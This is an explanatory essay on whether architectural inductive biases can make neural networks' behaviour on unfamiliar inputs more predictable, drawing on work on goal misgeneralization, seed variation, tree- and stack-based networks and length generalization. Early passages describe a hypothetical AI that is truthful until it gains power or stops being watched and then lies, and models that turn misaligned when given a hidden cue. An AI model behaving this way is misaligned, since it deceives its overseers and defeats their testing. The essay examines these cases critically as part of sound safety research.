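# Could architectural inductive biases make out-of-distribution behavior more predictable for safety?

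## What predictable behavior on unfamiliar inputs means

An architectural inductive bias is a tendency, built into a neural network's design, to generalize from data in some ways rather than others. Every network has one, whether or not its designers chose it. This matters for safety because a network in use will eventually receive inputs unlike anything in its training data, and the people responsible for it want to know beforehand what it will do.

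A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of simple arithmetic operations. Its architecture consists of its components, the connections between them and the operations they perform, all of which engineers fix before training. Its weights are the numbers those operations use, often billions of them, and they usually start out random. During training, a program runs the network on examples, measures the error of each output, adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this until the error is small. Engineers therefore design the architecture themselves but influence the weights only through the data and the training procedure.

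The transformer is the standard architecture for language. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token as a list of numbers. Each layer has two steps. The attention step adds to each token's list a weighted mixture of other tokens' lists. It computes the weights from the text itself, so a pronoun's list can take in information from the noun it refers to. The feed-forward step passes each token's list through a small network, separately from the others. A large model stacks dozens of these layers and uses the last layer's output to compute a probability for every possible next token. Little in this design is specific to grammar, arithmetic or physics, so a transformer has to learn these from data and may not succeed.

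An out-of-distribution (OOD) input is of a kind the training data did not cover, such as a sequence longer than any in training or a new combination of familiar parts. Ordinary testing misses such inputs because developers usually measure accuracy on a random share of their data held back from training, which resembles the rest.

### Why the data leave the choice open

*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) uses a toy problem to show how little examples determine about unseen inputs. A rule assigns to each whole number from 0 to 18 a number from the same range, and a learner has seen that 4 goes to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. One rule that fits is f(x) = x, which most people would choose and which sends 0 to 0. Another is f(x) = x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11), with only the remainder kept after division by 19. It fits just as well because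 the added product is zero at the three known points, but it sends 0 to 9. In all, 19^16 rules fit the three cases, about 288 quintillion, and exactly 19^15 of them send 0 to any given value. In general, with n possible inputs, k possible outputs and m observed cases, k^(n−m) rules agree with the observations, and at every unseen input they split evenly over the k possible answers. More examples leave fewer rules that fit, but those rules still split evenly at each unseen input.

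Which rule is simplest depends on the language used to write the rules, so a learner can't pick the simplest rule without first picking a language. The past success of simple rules doesn't settle the choice either, because a record of past problems is itself a finite set of examples and the same count applies to it. Ebtekar and colleagues conclude that any learner that makes meaningful predictions starts with a preference that did not come from its data.

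The philosopher Nelson Goodman made a related point with an invented color word. An object is "grue" if it is green and someone observes it before a certain future date, or if it is blue and nobody does. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. The two descriptions differ only in what they predict for emeralds first observed after that date, which would be green under one and blue under the other.

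The philosopher Marcus Arvan gives a safety version in a January 2025 opinion piece for Scientific American, *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*. One system always tells humans the truth, while another tells the truth until it gains power over humanity on a set date and then lies. Their records up to that date are identical. The date could be replaced by any condition that held throughout training, such as a human watching or the system having no access to money. A system that is safe only while that condition holds will pass every test that developers run while it holds.

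Milder cases occur in practice. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent in a small grid world that earns a point for each apple and loses one whenever a monster catches it. If it has picked up a shield, the collision destroys both the monster and the shield. The best policy is to collect shields while there are monsters and apples once they are gone. One agent trained only on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always present. In 200-step tests, it often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields instead of apples. Shields had never earned it a reward, but "prefer shields" and "prefer shields while there are monsters" both did well in training. An agent trained on 100-step episodes, which included periods without monsters, behaved correctly. Language models can also learn conditional rules. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński,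 Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes models that gave no misaligned answers to standard test questions but gave some when the question contained a cue from the harmful part of their training data.

Arvan concludes that reliable alignment is impossible, which is more than the argument supports. Counting the rules that fit the data shows that the treacherous one is not excluded, but not that a learner is as likely to arrive at it as at the honest one. The same reasoning would make it impossible to predict the color of the next emerald. Apart from chance, inductive bias determines which of the equally well-fitting rules a learner adopts. Gordon and desJardins, in a survey of methods for selecting biases, start from Tom Mitchell's 1980 definition of bias as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" beyond consistency with the examples.

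Knowing a model's inductive bias can help predict its behavior on unfamiliar inputs. AISafety.info, which publishes introductory texts on AI safety, imagines someone who logs their energy level for a few days, joins the points with straight lines and extends the outermost lines indefinitely. The fit is tolerable near the data, but far from it the curve falls forever, however many points the person adds, and anyone who knows the method can predict this. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope make a similar argument about neural networks. Many architectures favor functions that vary slowly with the input, and an abrupt switch from honest to treacherous behavior looks like fast variation, so training should not produce it by default. The argument is weakest where it treats betrayal as fast variation. As a reader objected in a comment on the AISafety.info text, it is unclear how to tell whether behavior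 that abstract is "fast" in the mathematical sense.

Architecture is one of several sources of bias, along with the training algorithm and the starting weights. It is attractive because engineers can write it down and inspect it before training starts. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) points out that the training objective doesn't constrain behavior outside the training distribution. Extra assumptions are therefore needed, and an architecture fitted to the task is one way to build them in.

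### Four things one might forecast

"Predictable" covers several different achievements, and a structure that helps with one may do nothing for another.

Predicting behavior on unfamiliar inputs can mean forecasting which rule a model will follow where training left the choice open. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives the example of an agent that trains with a coin in a fixed place. If the coin is moved, the agent may travel competently to the wrong spot. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) defines a training environment as ambiguous between two goals if, under every distribution of situations in training, the same policies are optimal for both. Training in such an environment may produce an agent that pursues the unintended goal elsewhere, though the claim includes no probability of this happening.

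Estimating the odds takes experiments. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents to reach an object of a given shape and color in a maze, and trained some of them on a second goal object in a later stage. They then put each agent in mazes with two objects, covering 276 pairings, and recorded which object it reached first. They gave each object a single score based on some of an agent's choices, and these scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often in about 90% of the remaining pairs. Shape tended to influence choices more than color did, which matches earlier findings about this type of image-processing network, and preferences from the first stage of training often persisted after the second. Brown and Young also built a small mathematical model that predicts an agent's preferences from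 its sequence of training goals with good accuracy. These are toy mazes, but they show that it can be possible to predict which rule an agent will learn even when the training data fits more than one.

Seed spread is how much behavior differs between training runs that share architecture and data but use different random seeds, the numbers that determine the initial weights and the order of the data. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, trained 50 copies of a common image classifier that differed only in seed. On ordinary test images the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.11 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same images they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, about twenty times as large. A copy's accuracy on the ordinary images barely predicted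 its accuracy on the pixelated ones. In another experiment, two retinal-scan models had nearly identical calibration (the match between stated confidence and actual accuracy) on four familiar camera types but clearly different calibration on a fifth type not used in training.

In current systems, training runs that differ only in their random seed can still perform alike on familiar inputs and differently on unfamiliar ones. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy, 2026) adapted a speech-recognition model to 460 hours of audiobook recordings six times. Every run started from the same weights, so the seed could affect only things such as the order of the data. Word error rates differed by at most 0.04 percentage points on held-out audiobooks but by up to 8.57 points on recordings from a different collection, where the run with the best audiobook score did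 worst. Scale may reduce this variation. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) found that the next-token predictions of larger language models become more alike again late in training, while those of smaller models never do.

The failure boundary is the point past which a model stops being reliable as some measurable property of its inputs changes, such as sequence length or fog density. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) describes six imaginary self-driving systems that all have the same average performance, 62.5%. In one, success depends on how winding the road is, and a simple curve with that single input predicts it well, so an operator could keep the car off mountain roads. In another, success depends on fog in the same way. Predicting success for two more requires both variables. The last two fail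 in scattered patches that no simple formula captures, so they may have no usable boundary.

A guaranteed property is one shown to hold for every input in a stated set, either for any learned weights or for the particular weights checked. If the last operation in a motor controller caps every command at a fixed limit, no input or weights can produce a command above that limit. But a guarantee covers only the property it states, so the motor may still start at the wrong moment. Testing provides weaker assurance. D'Amour and colleagues describe "contracts", explicit statements of expected behavior that a stress test can falsify, but a test can do so only on the inputs someone thought to try. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* holds that full verification is no longer feasible for many systems, especially general-purpose ones, which leaves probabilistic forecasts for most of their behavior.

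### Predictable and correct

None of these forecasts requires the model to be right. *Artificial Intelligence Nomenclature Identified From Delphi Study on Key Issues* (2022) separates predictability from reliability because failure can be predictable. Three hypothetical models illustrate the difference. All are equally accurate on familiar inputs, and their developers have trained each one many times with different random seeds.

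| Model | OOD accuracy across seeds | Forecast for the next run | How far off the forecast may be |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% to 95%, average 80% | 80% | 20 points |
| B | about 70% every time | 70% | a point or two |
| C | 0% every time | 0% | nothing |

Model A is the most accurate on average but the hardest to forecast. If a job needs 65% accuracy, every run of B is good enough, but some runs of A are not. Model C is useless on unfamiliar inputs but perfectly predictable, so an operator who can recognize those inputs can send them to a person instead. The way C fails also matters. Shah and colleagues describe an agent that had learned to follow an expert partner. When they flipped its view of its surroundings upside down, it got stuck in one place. When they instead paired it with a partner that led it the wrong way, it kept following and accumulated penalties. An operator could learn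 to expect either failure, but getting stuck is much easier to tolerate.

Training A twenty times and keeping the best run works if the developers have test cases of the unfamiliar kind. Without them, they would have to choose based on familiar inputs, which in the speech experiment would have picked the worst of the six runs. Such tests may be impossible for the most dangerous situations. The essay *Giving AIs safe motivations* identifies the central difficulty as being unable to safely and directly test whether an advanced AI's motivations are safe. Model B is also limited, because its 70% is a forecast about the average, and the six driving systems show that models with equal averages can differ entirely in whether anyone can predict which inputs will go wrong.

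### The claim under examination

The claim is that explicit structure in a network's architecture makes its OOD behavior easier to predict than a standard transformer's, by enough to justify any loss of capability in safety-critical use. One doubt, which applies most to large language models, is that data and training matter more than architecture. The shield-collecting agent needed longer training episodes rather than a new design, and Brown and Young could predict preferences from training history while using one type of network throughout. Ebtekar and colleagues also cite Richard Sutton's "bitter lesson", that building human ideas of how thinking works into AI systems has not worked well in the long run, and note that image recognition has since moved to networks with still less built-in structure. The other doubt is that structure covers only the behavior its designer foresaw. A cap on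 motor commands works because someone anticipated excessive commands, but safety researchers worry most about inputs that nobody anticipated.

The families of structure to be examined are these:

- Tree-structured networks combine words along the branches of a sentence's grammatical tree.
- Recursive networks reuse the same layers; a looped transformer does so to compute for more steps without more weights.
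- Modular networks divide the work among subnetworks; in a mixture of experts, a learned router sends each token to a few of many.
- Equivariant networks guarantee that transforming the input, for example by rotating it, transforms the output in the corresponding way.
- Neurosymbolic systems combine learned neural components with explicit symbols, rules or programs.
- Networks with built-in physics, among them some weather models, compute part of their output from known physical equations and learn the rest.

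## Tree-structured networks that choose between two grammar rules

English questions are a simple example of training data that fit two rules. To turn "the zebra does chuckle" into a question, a speaker moves the auxiliary (the helping verb, here "does") to the front. The hierarchical rule moves the main verb's auxiliary, which a learner can find only by working out how the words group into phrases. The linear rule moves whichever auxiliary comes first. The rules give different results when the subject contains a clause with its own auxiliary. The hierarchical rule turns "your zebras that don't dance do chuckle" into "do your zebras that don't dance chuckle?", which is correct English. The linear rule turns it into "don't your zebras that dance do chuckle?"

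The linguist Noam Chomsky argued that children rarely hear sentences that distinguish the two rules, yet all learn the hierarchical one, so they must have an innate bias toward it. Other linguists dispute how rare such sentences are. In *Does syntax need to grow on trees?*, McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2020) asked which architectural features would give a neural network the same bias.

### The two tasks

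McCoy and colleagues generated 100,000 training examples from a small artificial grammar with 75 words. A marker at the end of each sentence told the network either to copy the sentence or to turn it into a question. Sentences to be copied could have a clause inside the subject, but sentences to be turned into questions never did, so every training question fit both rules. The 10,000 test questions all had such a clause. Most networks made errors later in these questions, so the score was the share of outputs that began with the main verb's auxiliary. Nearly all the other outputs began with the sentence's other auxiliary, so a score near 0 means that a network follows the linear rule rather than guessing, and a score near 1 means that it follows the hierarchical rule. The researchers trained 100 copies of each architecture with different random seeds and reported the median score.

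These were recurrent networks, an older design than the transformer. A sequential recurrent network reads one word at a time, updates a list of numbers after each word, and writes its output word by word, starting from the final list. The tree-structured version follows the sentence's parse tree, a diagram of how its words group into phrases. It merges the lists for two neighboring branches into one list for the phrase they form, repeating this until one list represents the whole sentence. To write the output, it works in reverse, splitting each phrase in two until it reaches single words. The researchers supplied the correct trees for both the input and the output.

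The fully tree-structured network had a median score of 0.99, compared with 0.03 for the matching sequential network. On familiar sentences, the tree network got the entire output right 96% of the time and the sequential network 88%. On the unfamiliar questions, the tree network got the entire output right 69% of the time, while every other network was close to zero. A network that used a tree only for reading scored 0.13, and one that used a tree only for writing scored 0.90 but failed on familiar sentences.

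A preference on one task might have nothing to do with hierarchy, so McCoy and colleagues added a second task, tense reinflection, which changes a past-tense sentence to the present. "My zebra by the yaks swam" should become "swims", because the subject is "zebra". A linear rule that matches the verb to the most recent noun would give "swim". The two rules always gave the same answer in training. The tree network again chose the hierarchical rule, with a median score of 0.94, while no sequential network that had learned the task scored above 0.04. Two of those sequential networks had favored the hierarchical rule on questions, with medians of 0.78 and 0.64, but both scored 0.00 on tense. The tree network's choice on one task was therefore a better guide to its choice on the other than it was for these two sequential networks.

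In the question task, supplying the correct output tree may have revealed part of the answer, because the two rules leave the remaining auxiliary in different places and so produce trees of different shapes. In tense reinflection, the two outputs differ only in the form of the verb and have the same tree, so this effect can't explain the 0.94.

### What the controls rule out

Unlike the sequential network, the tree network computes along a tree and receives information about each sentence's grammar. McCoy and colleagues ran further experiments to separate the effects of these two differences. The table gives median scores for the hierarchical rule.

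| Network | Questions | Tense |
|---|---|---|
| Tree-structured, correct trees | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Tree-structured, wrongly shaped trees | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| Sequential, parse brackets in the text | 0.35 | 0.00 |
| Sequential, no parse information | 0.01 to 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Network meant to form its own trees | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The wrongly shaped trees always branched to the right, whatever the sentence's grammar. The network still computed along a tree but no longer preferred the hierarchical rule, so tree-shaped computation is not enough by itself to produce that preference. The brackets tested whether parse information is enough without tree-shaped computation. They marked the correct phrases in both the input and the output text, but the network processed them like any other symbols. The brackets improved the score on questions, though it stayed below one half, and they did not help on tense.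 Parse information, at least in this form, is therefore not enough either.

The Ordered Neurons LSTM (last row) receives no trees. Its designers restricted how its memory updates so that it would form an implicit tree as it read. It followed the linear rule on both tasks, so that designers intended a network to have a bias is weak evidence that it does.

In a further control, the training data included sentences that only one of the two rules could explain. Both the tree network and the sequential network then learned whichever rule the data supported, with 100% first-word accuracy on questions. The tree network can therefore learn the linear rule, and its preference for the hierarchical rule is not guaranteed, because training data can override it.

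Training data could also lead a network without tree structure to learn the hierarchical rule. When McCoy and colleagues trained a sequential network on both tasks together, made the question data unambiguous and used auxiliaries throughout, its tense score rose from 0.04 to 0.99. They suspect that the question data happened to contain direct evidence about verb agreement. Unambiguous tense data did not help with questions, where the score stayed at 0.01.

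### Consistency across training runs

A network can follow the wrong rule as consistently as the tree network followed the right one. Three versions of the LSTM, a common type of sequential network, had median scores of 0.02, 0.05 and 0.01 on questions. From these results, one could predict that another LSTM would probably follow the linear rule. But one simple recurrent network had a median of 0.64 and ranged from 0.17 to 0.90 across seeds, so knowing its architecture and data would be little help in predicting the next run.

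The medians don't show whether the tree network's scores varied less across seeds than the LSTMs' scores did. A median of 0.99 means that at least half the runs scored 0.99 or more, and a median of 0.01 means that at least half scored 0.01 or less, but neither shows how the remaining runs scored.

The results website, *rnn hierarchical biases*, reports that the network with the wide range almost always chose the right auxiliary when the noun before the clause was the subject of the clause's verb, as in "that does laugh", and almost always chose the wrong one when that noun was the object, as in "that the walruses do visit". Neither grammar rule describes this pattern, but someone who sorted the inputs by clause type could use it to forecast many of the errors that can't be seen in the average score of 0.64.

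Small design choices with no obvious link to grammar also changed the outcome. One was the type of attention, which in these networks lets the part that writes the output look back at the words of the input. Switching from one common type to another raised the simple recurrent network's score from 0.43 to 0.64 but lowered that of the GRU, another sequential network, from 0.78 to 0.17. Keeping the numbers in the LSTM's memory within fixed bounds raised its score from 0.05 to 0.43. Architecture clearly influenced the choice of rule, but nobody could have predicted most of these effects from the design alone. The researchers found them only by training the networks and testing them on sentences for which the two rules give different outputs.

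### Networks that find their own trees

A program that generates sentences from a grammar can also output their correct trees. For real text, the trees have to come from a parser, which makes mistakes, so several researchers have tried to get the same bias from a network that works out the structure itself.

One attempt, the Tree Transformer, restricts attention so that a word exchanges information mainly with words in the same phrase, and its phrases grow from layer to layer until one covers the whole sentence. In *Tree Transformers are an Ineffective Model of Syntactic Constituency*, Ginn (2024) trained a large one on English text and examined its phrases. It usually joined "the" to a following noun, as linguists would expect. But in phrases such as "the happy dog" it joined "the" to "happy" about 80% of the time, and it kept relative clauses together in only about 5% of cases. It may simply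 have tended to join the first two words of a sentence.

Ginn also trained networks to detect agreement errors, using examples that fit both a hierarchical and a linear rule. The Tree Transformer and an ordinary transformer of the same type both scored about 96 out of 100 on F1, an accuracy measure, when tested on sentences like those in training. On sentences where the two rules gave different answers, the Tree Transformer averaged 66.1 over ten seeds and the ordinary transformer averaged 67.4. The built-in tree mechanism made almost no difference to which rule the network learned.

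DuSell and Cotterell (2025), in *Bearing Syntactic Fruit with Stack-Augmented Neural Networks*, had more success with a stack, a memory that releases the most recently stored item first. Parsing programs use stacks to keep track of unfinished phrases. If a sentence has a clause inside its subject, the program can store the subject, process the clause, and retrieve the subject when it reaches the main verb. DuSell and Cotterell replaced the attention step in one or two of a small transformer's five layers with a stack that can follow many possible parses at once. The network received no trees and had to learn how to use the stack.

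The table shows the probability that each network followed the hierarchical rule on the key word of an unfamiliar sentence. Each entry is the mean and standard deviation over five runs. In the passive task, the network turns an active sentence into a passive one.

| Task | Plain transformer | One stack layer | Two stack layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| English questions | 0.65 ± 0.25 | 0.73 ± 0.15 | 0.86 ± 0.17 |
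| German questions | 0.87 ± 0.26 | 1.00 ± 0.00 | 0.98 ± 0.04 |
| Tense reinflection | 0.15 ± 0.15 | 0.48 ± 0.15 | 0.17 ± 0.12 |
| Passive | 0.53 ± 0.34 | 0.61 ± 0.46 | 0.57 ± 0.38 |

The single stack layer raised the mean on every task, and the network produced the entire English question correctly 32% of the time, against 0.5% for the plain transformer. Variation between seeds almost disappeared on German questions but grew on the passive task, though five runs give only a rough estimate of it. Using a simpler type of stack in the single layer lowered the English question score to 0.33. Adding a stack did little harm to accuracy on familiar sentences, where all these transformers scored at least 98%. DuSell and Cotterell also cite earlier work in which the same design predicted ordinary English text better than a plain transformer with more parameters.

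Training can also add such a bias. *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (2026) compares three ways to add one to models that learn from limited text. One trains the model first on sequences of nested brackets, another builds syntactic structure into the model, and the third makes it favor recent words early in training and gradually relaxes that preference.

### What pretraining and data can do

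Mueller, Frank, Linzen and colleagues (2022), in *Coloring the Blank Slate*, gave tasks like these to transformers pretrained on a very large collection of general text. They concluded that the models acquire a hierarchical bias during pretraining and that the architecture alone does not provide it. DuSell and Cotterell reproduce some of the scores. On a variant of the English question task, four pretrained models scored 0.59, 0.87, 0.96 and 0.99, while DuSell and Cotterell's own plain transformer, without pretraining, averaged 0.38.

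Ginn found no such benefit in the agreement experiment, where a pretrained transformer scored 65.5 and one that started from random weights scored 67.4. The tasks and models differ, so the results don't directly conflict. Ginn also suggests that pretraining may have helped in the earlier work because the pretraining text contained sentences similar to the test sentences. If so, the test sentences weren't out-of-distribution for the pretrained models, and their success reflects what they learned from that text more than how they handle unfamiliar structures.

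Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, show how much the data can matter when the architecture stays the same. They trained small transformers on the question task with 50 random seeds for each version of the data. They kept the ambiguous questions and varied only the sentences the network had to copy. Some of these were center-embedded, with a clause between the subject and its verb, as in "the keys that unlock the cabinet are on the table". In the others, any extra clause came at the end. Without center-embedded sentences, none of the 50 runs learned the hierarchical rule. When all the copied sentences were center-embedded, most runs strongly favored it.

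The data also determined how predictable the runs were. When 99% of the copied sentences were of the simpler kind and 1% were center-embedded, every run followed the linear rule and scored 0% on the unfamiliar questions. Like Model C, these runs were easy to forecast because they were always wrong on certain inputs. With more even mixtures, many runs swung between the rules throughout training, although every run was perfect on familiar sentences. The runs that did settle ended near either 0% or 100%, so their average would be a poor forecast. If half settled on each rule, the average would be 50%, and no run would be close to it.

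Replacing just 1% of the center-embedded sentences in the training data with simpler ones sharply reduced the chance that a run would learn the hierarchical rule. To predict from the data which rule a run would learn, a developer would therefore need to know the data's composition in detail, which is feasible for an artificial grammar but much harder for text collected from the internet.

The variety of training sentences also mattered. Qin and colleagues varied the number of distinct parse-tree shapes among the sentences used for copying, all of which were center-embedded. With at least 50 shapes, the networks reliably learned the hierarchical rule. Training was unstable with 5 to 20 shapes and stable again with fewer than 5, but in the latter case the networks had memorized particular shapes instead of learning a general rule. A network that had copied sentences of only one shape applied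 the hierarchical rule to questions with that shape or a similar one, and its accuracy fell to chance level, about 25%, as the shapes became less similar. These networks were much less capable than those trained on varied data, but the boundary where they failed could be measured by counting the edits needed to turn a new sentence's parse tree into the one from training.

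## Formal-language tasks: forecasting which networks handle longer inputs

Making an input longer is a simple way to make it unfamiliar. For many tasks on strings of symbols, computer scientists know what kind of memory a machine needs to handle inputs of every length. If trained networks followed the same rules, a developer could forecast from a network's memory, before training it, which tasks it would perform correctly on inputs longer than any in training. This ability is called length generalization.

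The classification, called the Chomsky hierarchy, has four main levels. A machine at one level can also handle every task at the levels below it.

- Regular tasks need only a fixed number of internal states. In the parity task, a machine says whether a string contains an even number of b's. It switches between "even so far" and "odd so far" at each b, however long the string is.
- Context-free tasks also need a stack. To reverse a string, a machine stores each symbol as it reads and then takes them back, last one first. A fixed number of states is not enough, because there are 2^n strings of a's and b's of length n and the machine has to remember which one it read.
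- Context-sensitive tasks need a tape, a row of cells about as long as the input, any of which the machine can reach. To write a string twice, it must start again from the first symbol, which a stack would release last.
- The top level needs an unlimited tape. This is the Turing machine, which can carry out any computation.

### What each kind of memory made possible

In *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy*, Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2022) trained 20,910 models on 15 such tasks, using strings of up to 40 symbols for training and 41 to 500 for testing. The simplest design was a plain recurrent network, whose only memory is a fixed-size list of numbers. Another design added a stack, and a third added a tape. Because training works by small adjustments, the stack network gives a weight to each operation, such as storing or removing a symbol, and the stack's new contents are a weighted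 mixture of the possible results. The researchers also tested LSTMs and transformers.

The table shows each design's best score on seven of the tasks. The score is the percentage of correct output symbols, averaged over the unfamiliar lengths. Guessing scores about 50% on most tasks, but 20% on Solve Equation and Bucket Sort, which have five possible symbols.

| Task | Level | Plain | Stack | Tape | LSTM | Transformer |
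|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | Regular | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 52.0 |
| Reverse String | Context-free | 62.0 | 100 | 100 | 60.9 | 62.3 |
| Solve Equation | Context-free | 51.0 | 56.2 | 64.4 | 67.8 | 25.7 |
| Duplicate String | Context-sensitive | 50.3 | 52.8 | 100 | 57.6 | 52.8 |
| Binary Addition | Context-sensitive | 50.3 | 52.7 | 100 | 55.5 | 54.3 |
| Binary Multiplication | Context-sensitive | 50.0 | 52.7 | 58.5 | 53.1 | 52.2 |
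| Bucket Sort | Context-sensitive | 27.9 | 78.1 | 70.7 | 99.3 | 91.9 |

Delétang and colleagues count a score of 90% or more as success. By that standard, forecasts based on the hierarchy were correct for 40 of the 45 pairings of a task with the plain, stack or tape network. In the other five, the network failed a task it was forecast to solve. None of these three networks solved a task above its level in the hierarchy, so forecasts of failure were more dependable than forecasts of success.

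Two of the errors are on Solve Equation, where the network has to find the value from 0 to 4 that makes an equation true. The right-hand side comes last, so a machine that reads the input once has to work out the left-hand side for all five values in parallel. Neither the stack network nor the tape network learned to do this. The tape network also failed on binary multiplication and square roots. Multiplication takes a number of steps that grows with the square of the input length, but the network performs only a fixed number of steps per symbol. The levels of the hierarchy describe memory and give little information about computation time, which looped transformers are meant to supply. The fifth error was the tape network's failure on Bucket Sort, which requires putting symbols from a five-letter alphabet in order.

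Bucket Sort needs only five counters, which explains why the LSTM, which can learn to count, solved it while failing every other task above the regular level. The transformer fits the hierarchy worst. It solved Bucket Sort, which is near the top, but failed three of the four regular tasks. Its parity score never exceeded 52%, even with up to 25 layers and a hundred times as much training data. Its successes depended on how it produced its output. A version that wrote one symbol at a time, feeding each back in as input, reached 100% on Duplicate String but only 40.4% on Bucket Sort.

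Adding a stack to a network doesn't guarantee that it will solve stack-level tasks. Delétang and colleagues tested a recurrent network with a stack that follows many possible sequences of operations at once. The network scored only 62.4% on Reverse String, a stack-level task, but 100% on a tape-level task, finding a hidden symbol in a string written twice. The researchers suspect that the stack's many possible operations made the network hard to train.

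The tape network could move one cell at a time or jump left or right by exactly the length of the input, which makes it easier to duplicate a string. *How Finite Brains Generalize Without Bound* (2026), a theory of how networks can handle unlimited lengths, notes that the network got its best scores using this jump and that the designers added it by hand. Part of the solution was therefore built into the design, as it was when the tree-structured networks were given the correct parse trees.

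### Best runs and typical runs

Each score in the table is the best from ten random seeds and several training settings. Delétang and colleagues reported the best score because they wanted to know whether an architecture could learn the right algorithm at all. The hierarchy therefore forecasts what an architecture can learn, which may differ from what it will learn in a given training run. Their appendix gives the mean and standard deviation across seeds.

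| Network and task | Best | Mean and standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Plain, Parity | 100 | 95.5 ± 14.2 |
| Stack, Reverse String | 100 | 96.2 ± 12.1 |
| Tape, Duplicate String | 100 | 90.0 ± 16.3 |
| Tape, Binary Addition | 100 | 74.3 ± 10.6 |
| Tape, Missing Duplicate | 100 | 66.1 ± 23.3 |
| Plain, Duplicate String | 50.3 | 50.2 ± 0.0 |
| Transformer, Parity | 52.0 | 50.4 ± 0.7 |

Some of these averages probably combine perfect runs with much worse ones. The stack network's figures on Reverse String match nine perfect runs and one at about 62%, which is the plain network's best score without a stack. The tape network's figures on Missing Duplicate, the hidden-symbol task, fit roughly three perfect runs and seven near chance. In these examples, scores varied widely between seeds where the added memory made success possible, and hardly at all where the network lacked the memory it needed.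 The plain network's score on Duplicate String was the easiest to forecast because all its runs were near chance.

Delétang and colleagues report that every design came close to its best possible training performance on every task, so accuracy on familiar lengths was not enough to decide which runs to keep. A developer could have decided by testing the runs on longer strings, which a short program can generate in any quantity for tasks like these.

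The researchers also examined how some of the successful networks worked. When reversing a string, the stack network stored every symbol until the input ended and then removed them one by one, which is the textbook method. On parity it made no real use of the stack. These observations are better evidence than the scores of how the networks would handle strings longer than 500 symbols, although accuracy on some solved tasks fell slightly with length, probably because small numerical errors accumulated. Training data also mattered, as a stack network trained only on strings of fewer than ten symbols did not learn to reverse longer ones and seems to have memorized the short ones.

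The extra memory can slow training. On Reverse String, training took an average of 0.9 hours for the stack network, 1.6 for the transformer and 4.6 for the tape network. Recurrent networks are also much harder to scale up than transformers, because they have to read symbols in order while a transformer processes them all in parallel.

### A counting language for transformers

Researchers have since found a classification that suits plain transformers much better than the Chomsky hierarchy does, which suggests that a network's limits can be forecast even if it has no explicit memory.

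The transformer partly succeeded at Cycle Navigation, in which the network tracks a position on a ring of five places through a series of steps. Its best score was 61.9%, against 20% for guessing. Delétang and colleagues found that it spread its attention evenly over the string, which gave it the proportion of each kind of step rather than the number. One extra step changes that proportion by 1/20 in a string of 20 symbols but by only 1/500 in a string of 500, so the right answer becomes harder to distinguish from the others as strings get longer. Evenly spread attention works well for comparing amounts but poorly for tracking a state that changes with every symbol.

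C-RASP is a small programming language based on comparing counts. A program can check which symbol is at a position and count the positions up to that point that meet some condition. It can also add, subtract and compare counts, and combine the results with "and", "or" and "not". An extended version can look a fixed distance back or use repeating patterns, such as every third position. Programs have no memory that they can overwrite as they read.

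Checking whether brackets are balanced is a task that C-RASP can express. The program has four steps:

1. At each position, count the opening brackets so far (O) and the closing brackets so far (C).
2. Mark the position as bad if C is greater than O.
3. Count the bad positions.
4. Accept the string if, at the end, O equals C and there are no bad positions.

The program rejects the string "(()))(" because C is 3 and O is 2 at the fifth symbol, even though both are 3 at the end. The same four steps work for a string of any length.

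No C-RASP program can compute parity. A program can count the b's, but it can compare that number only with other counts and with fixed constants. Each comparison with a constant splits the possible numbers into a few unbroken ranges, such as "up to 7" and "8 or more", while even and odd numbers alternate forever. A program could list the even numbers individually ("0, or 2, or 4..."), but the list must be finite, so it would miss larger ones.

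C-RASP therefore ranks these tasks very differently from the Chomsky hierarchy. It can express balanced brackets, which are not a regular language, but it cannot express parity, which is regular and so sits at the lowest Chomsky level.

*A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) proves that the extended language cannot express copying an arbitrary string either. Suppose one person holds the first half of a string and another holds the second half. For any task the language can express, the first person needs to send a message whose length grows only with the logarithm of the string's length, because a few counts contain all the information the second person needs. A count up to 1,000 takes about 10 bits. But checking whether two halves of 1,000 binary symbols each are identical can require all 1,000 bits. Copying becomes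 possible if no symbol occurs twice, because the network can find the symbol it has just written in the original string and output the one after it.

### The guarantee and its tests

Huang and colleagues also proved that transformers trained by an idealized learner generalize to longer inputs on every task in the extended language. For each maximum length n, this learner considers only transformers that give the right output on every input up to length n/2. From these it picks one that is almost as simple as possible, by a measure that includes the number of layers, the numerical precision, the size of the weights and how strongly attention depends on position. Once n is large enough, every transformer it picks is correct on all inputs up to length n, twice the maximum training length.

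The proof works because there are only finitely many different algorithms below a given level of complexity. Each wrong algorithm makes its first mistake at some input length. Once training covers the longest of these lengths, only correct algorithms are left.

The theorem doesn't guarantee this for transformers trained in practice, because real training does not cover every string or reliably find the simplest perfect fit. It also doesn't specify the length at which generalization begins, or prove that transformers must fail on tasks outside the language when the test strings are only twice as long as the training strings.

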